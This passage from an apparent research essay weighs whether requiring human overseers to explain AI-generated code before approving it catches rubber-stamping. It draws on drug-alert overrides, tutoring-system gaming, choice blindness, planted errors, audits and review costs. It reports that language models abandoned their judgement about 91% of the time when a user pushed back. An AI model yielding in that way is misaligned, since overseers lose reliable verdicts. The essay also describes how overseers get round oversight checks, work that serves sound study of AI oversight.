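*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six medical centres for American military veterans. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, but 53% of the entries were "no reason provided", and only 20% were useful to the pharmacists who check the orders. A summary of the study, *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, reports that when prescribers did enter a reason, it was useful 43% of the time,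 and that some of the typed reasons were sarcastic.

A much larger set of records comes from two hospitals in Riyadh. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.2 million overridden alerts, 95% of the total, between June 2015 and December 2017. For 43% of the overrides, the physician picked "physician approved override" from a menu, which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. For another 38%, the menu entry recorded that no reason had been selected. Physicians typed something in fewer than one in 200 cases, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

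Other stock reasons sound more responsible. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports 2023 data in which clinicians overrode 98.9% of drug-allergy alerts, and three menu entries accounted for about 87% of their reasons. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor" among the most common reasons for overriding both allergy and interaction alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, clinicians promised in 650 of 742 overrides to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These may be sensible plans, but a clinician can choose them without knowing anything about the case, and the software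 can't check them at that point.

The menus are partly to blame. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found that ten American sites offered between 3 and 100 preset reasons, and that many sites included reasons irrelevant to drug interactions. Choosing from a menu takes the same click whether or not the clinician has thought about the patient. Clinicians in the blood pressure study also entered 98 free-text comments, which often gave real reasons, such as the patient being unable to tolerate the recommended drug. But people who volunteer a comment usually have something to say, so compulsory comments might not be as informative.

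A useless reason doesn't mean the decision was wrong. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the Riyadh overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. They sampled most types of alert about equally, so 79% isn't the rate for the hospitals as a whole. For warnings about duplicate drugs, which made up four-fifths of all alerts, they judged 32 of 37 overrides appropriate. A grader who rejected every override with a missing reason or the reason "physician approved override" would have flagged 81% of the overrides, most of which were probably sound. The physicians may have understood their patients well and been tired of needless warnings. For inpatients, the software produced about three alerts for every medication ordered. By contrast, the antibiotic prompt in Meeker and colleagues' trial, which did change what clinicians prescribed, appeared only for doubtful prescriptions.

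Clinicians seem to override alerts more often than they used to. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* reports that they overrode about 50% of drug-allergy alerts in 1995, 80% in 2002 and 90% in 2013. These figures come from separate studies and measure only how often clinicians override alerts, so they don't show that the same people's reasons became less meaningful with practice.

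### Students who game tutoring software

Tutoring software gives students problems to solve, offers hints, and lets them move on when they answer correctly. Some students exploit these features to advance without engaging with the material, for instance by requesting hints until the answer is obvious. Ryan Baker and other education researchers call this gaming the system. A careless overseer might do something similar at an explanation gate that gives hints and unlimited retries, since each rejection reveals a little more about what the grader will accept.

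Researchers have seen gaming in several tutoring systems. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) reports that its frequency depends on how complex and difficult a system's teaching is, so a rate from one classroom would be a poor guide to the rate in an office. The paper also cites research in which students who gamed improved little or not at all over time, which is unusual for tutoring software. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) reports that studies have repeatedly linked gaming to worse short-term and long-term learning.

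The link between gaming and poor learning doesn't prove that gaming prevents learning, because students who already don't understand the material have more reason to game. Either way, an explanation requirement is weaker. If gaming prevents learning, overseers who game the requirement won't learn from it. If poor understanding leads to gaming, the overseers it most needs to catch will try hardest to get around it.

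Baker and colleagues have suggested that gaming educational software may be an extreme form of self-regulated learning, in which students manage their own effort and strategy. On this view, a student who games the software has worked out what it rewards and decided how much effort to put in. An overseer with forty approvals waiting might do the same.

### Explanations borrowed from an AI

A language model can write a fluent explanation of a function in seconds, so an overseer can paste one in without having read the function. The effort of bluffing, b, is then very small. The bluff is also more likely to pass, because the model's text may be accurate, specific and better written than an honest overseer's own attempt.

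The grader can't tell from the text alone how the overseer used the AI. Some of the practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend asking a language model to explain unfamiliar code, as a way to rebuild understanding. An overseer who studied the answer and tested it against the code could submit nearly the same text as one who submitted it unread. Practitioners also warn that the answer may be wrong. One says an AI asked about code may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than admitting ignorance.

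Several findings suggest that people will borrow explanations if they can. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students first had 20 minutes to write a short proposal, with no rule for or against using AI. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 59 said they had used it, mostly to improve their writing, though eight had it generate part or all of the text. Maintainers of open-source projects complain about AI-generated descriptions that only restate the code.

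In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers could edit an AI-written paragraph expressing their political opinion, then choose between it and their own version. Without any warning, only 23.1% edited the AI's paragraph, and 57.8% preferred it to their own. In a sample of 669 writers, warnings that AI might distort their views had no reliable effect on either figure. An overseer who hasn't read the code has less basis for correcting an AI's account of it than these writers had for correcting an account of their own opinions. A reminder on the form that AI makes mistakes probably won't help much.

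Human graders may not discount polished text enough either. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though generative AI is widely used.

In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, 300 were rubber stamps, and the requirement caught 240 of them. If the overseers in 150 of those 240 cases pasted in an AI's explanation and passed, the detection rate would fall from 80% to 30%, while the false alarm rate would stay at 20%.

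| | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubber stamps flagged | 240 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Approvals with understanding flagged | 140 of 700 | 140 of 700 |
| All approvals flagged | 380 | 230 |
| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 39% |
| Share of passing approvals that are rubber stamps | 10% | 27% |

Without a requirement to explain outputs, 30% of approvals would be rubber stamps. The requirement reduces that to 27%, and most of the overseers it flags understand their work.

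Competent overseers who write badly will probably use AI too, so fewer of them will fail. If the false alarm rate drops to 5%, the requirement flags 125 of every 1,000 approvals, 72% of them correctly. This greater accuracy could lead a manager to think the requirement is working well, but 24% of the approvals that pass are still rubber stamps. More people may also bluff once it is safe. If the number of rubber stamps rises from 300 to 500 in every 1,000, with detection at 30% and false alarms at 20%, 47% of the approvals that pass are rubber stamps.

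Borrowing the AI's explanation can occasionally expose the overseer. If the explanation includes the fact that the bill-splitting function loses a cent, an overseer who pastes it in unread will submit a description of the fault along with their approval, and a grader should catch that. But if the AI can find the fault, the organisation could have asked it to review the function without involving the overseer.

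### Sincere reasons for choices people never made

People can also give convincing reasons without bluffing or borrowing. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported in an interview afterwards.

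Most people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features found only on the face they had rejected. Independent raters found these reasons as detailed, emotional and confident as those people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

People might not care much about faces in photographs, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used moral questions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, including some about current controversies such as government surveillance of email. They had 160 people in a park rate their agreement with 12 statements on paper. A hidden slip then reversed the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings, and the researchers asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. People missed 31%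 of the reversals even when they had marked the most extreme point on the scale.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the swap with AI output. Fifty people recruited online chose the better AI reply in each of 20 pairs and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps. Language models then sorted the reasons by content, with manual checks.

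| What the person wrote | Share of 200 swaps |
| --- | --- |
| Said that this was not the reply they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply they had rejected | 21% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either reply | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other reply, which contained factual errors, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

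When people did not notice that the replies had been swapped, the reasons they gave were no shorter than genuine ones and took no longer to write. The condition that unfounded explanations take more effort than genuine ones therefore failed, even though nobody was trying to cheat. The software blocked pasting and checked that reasons were long and varied enough, but about a third were still too vague to match to either reply.

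The reasons did carry some information, since a grader who compared each one with the reply on the page would have found that about a third described a different text. To measure how useful this check is, a researcher would have to apply it to the reasons for unswapped choices and count the false alarms.

Choice blindness is a stronger objection to asking overseers why they approved an artifact than to asking them how it works. A preference between faces is a matter of taste, so the person's stated reason can only be checked against their memory. But if an overseer explains how a function rounds each share, a grader can compare the explanation with the code, whatever led the overseer to approve it.

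People who miss a change to their judgement may also still remember the original. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings altered by three points. People missed about 41% of the alterations. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been wrong and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases. Likewise, an overseer who doubted the code but still wrote a confident justification might recall the doubt if asked again, whereas one who never looked at the code would have formed none.

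### Checks that are harder to fake

Unannounced follow-up questions make a prepared answer less useful. An overseer who has pasted in an account of how the function rounds still has to work out what happens when three people split $10.00. The best evidence comes from tutoring software. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) tested hints that appeared under rules too complex for students to guess. Some hints were partly worked steps that students had to finish. Students using this system showed no sign of more gaming than a control group, and they were less likely to request hints without stopping to think. The system differed from the control version in several ways, so unpredictability may not explain the results. Neither Sankaranarayanan's trial nor Tao and colleagues' tested surprise questions for overseers.

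Requiring live answers without AI makes it harder to borrow an explanation, but there is little direct evidence of this. The universities' oral examinations and Sankaranarayanan's repair task both exposed a lack of understanding behind work that looked fine, but neither compared live and written explanations from the same people. Live questioning also causes false alarms.

If an AI asks the questions, an overseer might pass by arguing with it. In another of Wu's experiments, a language model chose the better of two replies, and the experimenter then told it that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median model switched to the other reply 91% of the time. Several of the models were small or older, and two chatbot replies are often close in quality, so a newer model with a clear rubric might switch less often. Still, it would be safer to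 have a person handle disputes over a failed explanation.

Planting errors makes it possible to check overseers without judging their explanations. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, ten of the students who had to justify each decision accepted all eight suggestions, including four that were deliberately flawed. This showed that they hadn't distinguished good suggestions from bad, even though they had given a reason for every decision. Rejecting a flawed suggestion doesn't prove understanding, though, since many students did so for the wrong reason.

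Planting several faults gives a clearer result than planting one. Suppose overseers who understand code notice 80% of planted faults and habitual rubber-stampers notice 10%. If a team plants three faults in each person's work over a month and flags anyone who misses at least two, it will flag about 97% of the rubber-stampers and 10% of the others. The 80% figure is the share that Oertel and colleagues' participants found in AI-assisted code, and it is probably too generous because the researchers told them there were faults to find. The check identifies people who tend to rubber-stamp, but doesn't show whether they understood a particular artifact.

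An overseer could ask an AI to look for the planted errors. Unlike borrowing an explanation, this would help, because an overseer who routinely has a second AI check the code will also catch some real faults. But both AIs may miss the same faults, so a team that wants to know what its overseers add to AI review should plant faults that AI reviewers tend to overlook.

Auditing a sample of decisions can find bad ones behind reasons that sound acceptable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a review of 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate because the drugs put patients at risk of problems such as seizures or dangerously low blood pressure. More than half of the clinicians had inappropriately overridden at least three alerts. The clinicians' most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", and someone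 reading only the reasons would have had little idea of the risks or the repeated inappropriate overrides.

Auditors can reach fairly consistent verdicts. In a pilot for the Riyadh study, the two pharmacists agreed on whether overrides were appropriate with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.58 for the human and machine graders in Smith and Zilles's study of code explanations. But such an audit tests whether the decision was right, so an overseer who approves a correct output without checking it will pass. To detect that kind of approval, the auditor also has to question the overseer.

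The threat of an audit could deter bluffing if the penalty for failing one is large enough. In the example with 12 minutes of reading, suppose a team audits one approval in twenty, and an audit catches 90% of bluffs and wrongly faults 5% of honest approvals. The expected penalty for bluffing is now only a twentieth as large, so failing an audit would have to be as bad for the overseer as about five and a half hours of work before reading became the better option. Some people might find embarrassment in front of colleagues that bad. The Riyadh pharmacists reviewed old records, so their audit can't show whether physicians would have behaved differently if they had expected it.

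### Whether overseers learn to game the requirement

None of these experiments followed AI overseers long enough to show whether they learn to game the explanation requirement. The experiments by Tao and colleagues, Wu, and Sankaranarayanan each took at most a few hours of a participant's time. Some participants gave empty answers from the start, but none had months to learn which phrases pass, share them with colleagues, or set up an AI to write them.

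Clinicians have had that long, and the results differ between settings. In the antibiotic trial, inappropriate prescribing was still low after 18 months, so requiring reasons doesn't always stop working within a year or two. But the reasons clinicians gave could have become emptier over that time. The drug alerts show that empty reasons can be normal in a system people use every day, but not whether clinicians began by writing better ones.

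To test whether overseers are learning to game the grader, an employer could follow the same group each month and record the share of their explanations that pass and the share of planted errors they catch. If both shares rise while the work stays about equally difficult, the overseers are probably getting better at reviewing. If more explanations pass but the overseers catch no more planted errors, they have probably learned to write what the grader accepts.

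## What the requirement costs in time and attention

Explaining an artifact takes time, even for overseers who already understand it. The experiments give a rough idea of how much, but the time depends heavily on the size of the artifact and how many attempts people need.

### Time per explanation

In Sankaranarayanan's trial with novice programmers, the median participant spent 14.2 minutes at the explanation gate, and participants reached it 6.6 times on average. That is about 2.15 minutes each time. At that rate, an overseer with 40 approvals a day would spend 86 minutes of it explaining. The group with the gate spent 16.4 minutes longer building in total than the group with unrestricted AI. If the gate caused all of that delay, the overseer's daily total would be 99 minutes.

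Both figures assume that an approval covers about as much code as one encounter with the gate, and that professionals explain as slowly as novices. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts per encounter, at about 54 seconds per attempt. The daily time in minutes is n × k × a × t, where n is the number of approvals per day, k the number of parts to explain in each, a the number of attempts per part and t the minutes per attempt. For 40 approvals at 54 seconds per attempt, the daily time varies with k and a as follows.

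| What each approval involves | Parts | Attempts per part | Time per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One short piece of code, passed at once | 1 | 1 | 36 min |
| One short piece, with the trial's average attempts | 1 | 2.4 | 1 h 26 min |
| One short piece, with a stricter grader | 1 | 4 | 2 h 23 min |
| A change with three parts | 3 | 2.4 | 4 h 18 min |
| A change as large as the trial's whole app | 6.6 | 2.4 | 9 h 28 min |

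The time in the last row is longer than a working day, and some changes are far larger than a beginner's app. One practitioner told Lyu and colleagues about finding 10,000 or 20,000 lines of agent-written code.

Participants probably spent some of their time at the gate reading code they would otherwise have skipped, which is what the requirement is meant to make people do. Overseers who already read carefully should lose only the time it takes to write their explanations. Six of the developers interviewed by Oertel and colleagues said they already spend extra time on AI-generated solutions to make up for understanding them less well.

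Justifications can be much quicker. In Tao and colleagues' writing experiment, giving a reason added about 22 seconds per suggestion among the more selective students. At that rate, justifying 40 approvals would add about 15 minutes, though nobody graded the reasons in the experiment.

### More output for the same number of overseers

Forty approvals a day is high but plausible. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying he had shipped 22 AI-written pull requests in one day and 27 the day before. At the gate's pace, explaining 27 short changes would take 58 minutes. If each change were the size of the trial's app, explaining them all would take more than six hours.

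Companies can generate more code by paying for more computing, but overseers don't get more hours in the day to review it. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, describes the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, each engineer contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing code line by line.

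Suppose an engineer approved one change a day in 2024 and changes have stayed the same size. Explaining every change would have taken about two minutes a day then and 97 minutes a day now. If output doubled again, it would take more than three hours a day. If changes have grown larger rather than more numerous, each explanation has to cover more code.

The 45-fold increase isn't a direct measure of approvals, because the filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code reaches products without human editing. Other measures have risen less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, and that 130 research staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold increase in their own output. Reviewers who were already busy would find even a fourfold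 increase hard to handle.

Reviewers seem to be busy. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced an AI reviewing product in March 2026, calls human review a bottleneck and reports that reviewers skim many pull requests. Before the company used AI reviewers, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, though some of the others may have needed none.

Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe the same problem with written reports. Someone using generative AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert needs hours to check and correct it. Authors used to do about 80% of the work and reviewers 20%, but the shares have roughly reversed. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". Tate and Yang base this on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so the percentages are impressions, not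 measurements. They also report burnout and resignations among expert reviewers, whose junior replacements may sign off more readily.

An explanation requirement can reduce the time overseers have for reading. An overseer who has seven minutes per change and must spend two writing has only five to look for errors. Managers can avoid this by allowing fewer approvals per person. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues would limit changes to a size that people can meaningfully review. Smaller changes are easier to explain, but there are more of them, so the total time falls only if the team also accepts less AI output.

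### Annoyance and expertise

In the gate trial, 72% of gated participants at first called the gate "annoying" or "an obstacle". Annoyed users may switch such a check off if they can. Claude Code normally asked users for permission before running commands, and they could approve with one click. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had bypassed these prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. A gate that requires users to write a paragraph takes more effort than a click, so it would probably have to be compulsory.

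Experts may also benefit less than novices from having to explain AI outputs. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, in which support that helps beginners becomes useless or harmful to people who know more. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge did better by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with more knowledge did worse by 0.428. One explanation is that experts have to attend to guidance they don't need.

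The gate's guiding questions are support of this kind, so an expert who has to answer them may waste time and learn nothing. However, the studies measured learning, not whether anyone caught an error. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task, not professional standing. A senior engineer may know the programming language thoroughly and still be a novice about a function that an AI wrote a minute ago.

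Sankaranarayanan suggests that the gate could require less of users as they become more competent. This would save experts' time, but a gate that relaxes after a run of good explanations would also relax for someone who had learned what the grader accepts. Occasional planted errors could show whether a person was competent enough for the lighter checks.

### Attention after many prompts

Anthropic's research on permission prompts provides the most direct evidence that approvals become careless with repetition. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

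Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that would replace most of these prompts, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. The people who had seen more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, most people failed this large planted-error test of ordinary approval. The automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 89.6%.

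Reminders in medical records show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them about vaccines, screening and other recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

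Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. They cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study was observational, and accepting a reminder doesn't prove that someone thought about it. But the results suggest that redundant prompts may do more harm than a heavy workload, and a form that repeats the same question for forty similar changes will seem redundant.

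Too many messages can also make people remember less of what they read. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* reports that each additional message per week reduced health-care providers' odds of recalling a message's content by 41% (uncertainty range 13% to 61%). If half of them would normally recall a message, about 37% would recall it if they received one more message per week.

Nobody in these studies had to write an explanation. Writing may keep people more alert than clicking does, or it may tire them sooner. The gate trial can't show which, because participants encountered the gate fewer than seven times on average. A researcher could test this by planting errors early and late in a day of 40 explained approvals.

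### Explaining everything, a sample or only the riskiest work

Organisations can reduce the time and attention the requirement takes by asking for fewer explanations. The table is based on an assumed 40 approvals a day, four of them high-stakes, and 2.15 minutes per explanation.

| Policy | Explanations per day | Time per day | High-stakes approvals explained | Other approvals explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
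| Explain everything | 40 | 86 min | 100% | 100% |
| Random 5% | 2 | 4 min | 5% | 5% |
| High-stakes only | 4 | 9 min | 100% | 0% |
| High-stakes plus a random 5% of the rest | 5.8 | 12 min | 100% | 5% |

Random sampling works well for identifying habitual rubber-stampers, provided the grader can recognise poor explanations. Suppose someone understands none of the 40 artifacts they approve each day, and the grader fails 80% of explanations from people who don't understand. With a 5% sample, each approval has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of leading to a failed explanation. The chance of at least one failure in n approvals is

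1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ,

which is 80% after one day and more than 99.9% after a five-day week.

One failure is weak evidence, though. With a false alarm rate of 20%, a colleague who understands everything has a 33% chance of failing at least once in a day and an 87% chance in a week. It is better to count failures over two weeks. By then, each person has explained about 20 approvals, and on average the rubber-stamper has failed 16 and the colleague four. Flagging anyone with at least ten failures would catch more than 99.9% of such rubber-stampers and wrongly flag about 0.3% of people who understand.

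If overseers paste in AI explanations and the detection rate drops to 30%, the same rule catches only 5% of rubber-stampers. The team would then need about 110 explanations per person, or 11 weeks of sampling, to catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of other overseers. These calculations also ignore that people learn while writing explanations, which would lower the detection rate further.

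Sampling does little to protect any particular artifact. With a 5% sample and an 80% detection rate, it stops only 4% of rubber stamps, which isn't enough if a single bad approval could expose customers' data.

Requiring explanations only for high-stakes work protects the most important work and leaves time to explain each piece thoroughly. Amazon similarly limited a stricter review rule to critical systems. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by prompting AI, the company's 90-day "code safety reset" required two-person review and documented approval for changes to about 335 of these systems. Developers already make this distinction informally. Some participants in Oertel and colleagues' study accept a poorer understanding of code that is noncritical, simple or easy to verify, and some practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review demand less understanding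 of disposable prototypes than of software they must maintain for years.

Overseers may also pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital made the criteria more selective, alerts fell by 75% and clinicians accepted them more readily. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. They may examine plans more closely or just disagree with them more often.

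It is hard to decide which work is high-stakes before anyone has understood it. At Anthropic, a one-line change to a production service looked routine, but the AI reviewer found that it would have stopped the service from authenticating users. A rule based on the length of a change would have missed it, but one based on the system being changed might have caught it. Adding a small random sample of other work would reveal some of these mistakes and take about four more minutes a day.

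### The price of a prevented error

Most explanations prevent no error, because most artifacts are fine. In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, 300 were rubber stamps. The requirement flagged 240 of those, along with 140 approvals by overseers who understood the artifact. Suppose 2% of all the artifacts are faulty, overseers who understand an artifact always notice its faults, and each flag leads to ten more minutes of reading that reveals any fault. Writing the explanations takes 36 hours and the extra reading takes 63. This prevents about five errors (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 4.8), or one for about every 21 hours of work.

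The requirement is worth the time if an error would corrupt a payments database, but not if it would misalign a button on a prototype. The time needed to prevent each error also rises as AI improves and faulty artifacts become rarer. If only 0.2% of artifacts are faulty, preventing one error takes about 207 hours.

In the gate trial, gated participants spent an extra 16.4 minutes building the app, and their repair rate without AI was 38 percentage points higher. Each additional successful repair therefore took about 43 extra minutes of building time. Because the repair rates are uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from 26 minutes to about two hours.

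The gate is worthwhile only if the fault occurs and someone has to fix it unaided. One of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources claims that an incident takes four hours to fix instead of ten minutes when nobody understands the code. If so, the gate saves time overall when more than about one app in five has such an incident. But some developers in Lyu and colleagues' study hand repairs back to a coding agent and rely on automated tests to check the result. Where that works, understanding the code saves much less time.

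AI review is an alternative to requiring explanations. Anthropic's service costs $15 to $25 per pull request and takes about 20 minutes. The company reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. If an overseer's time costs $100 an hour, the 99 hours in the example come to about $10 per approval, so requiring explanations is cheaper. But AI review takes none of the overseer's time until it finds something, which matters more when reviewers are the bottleneck.
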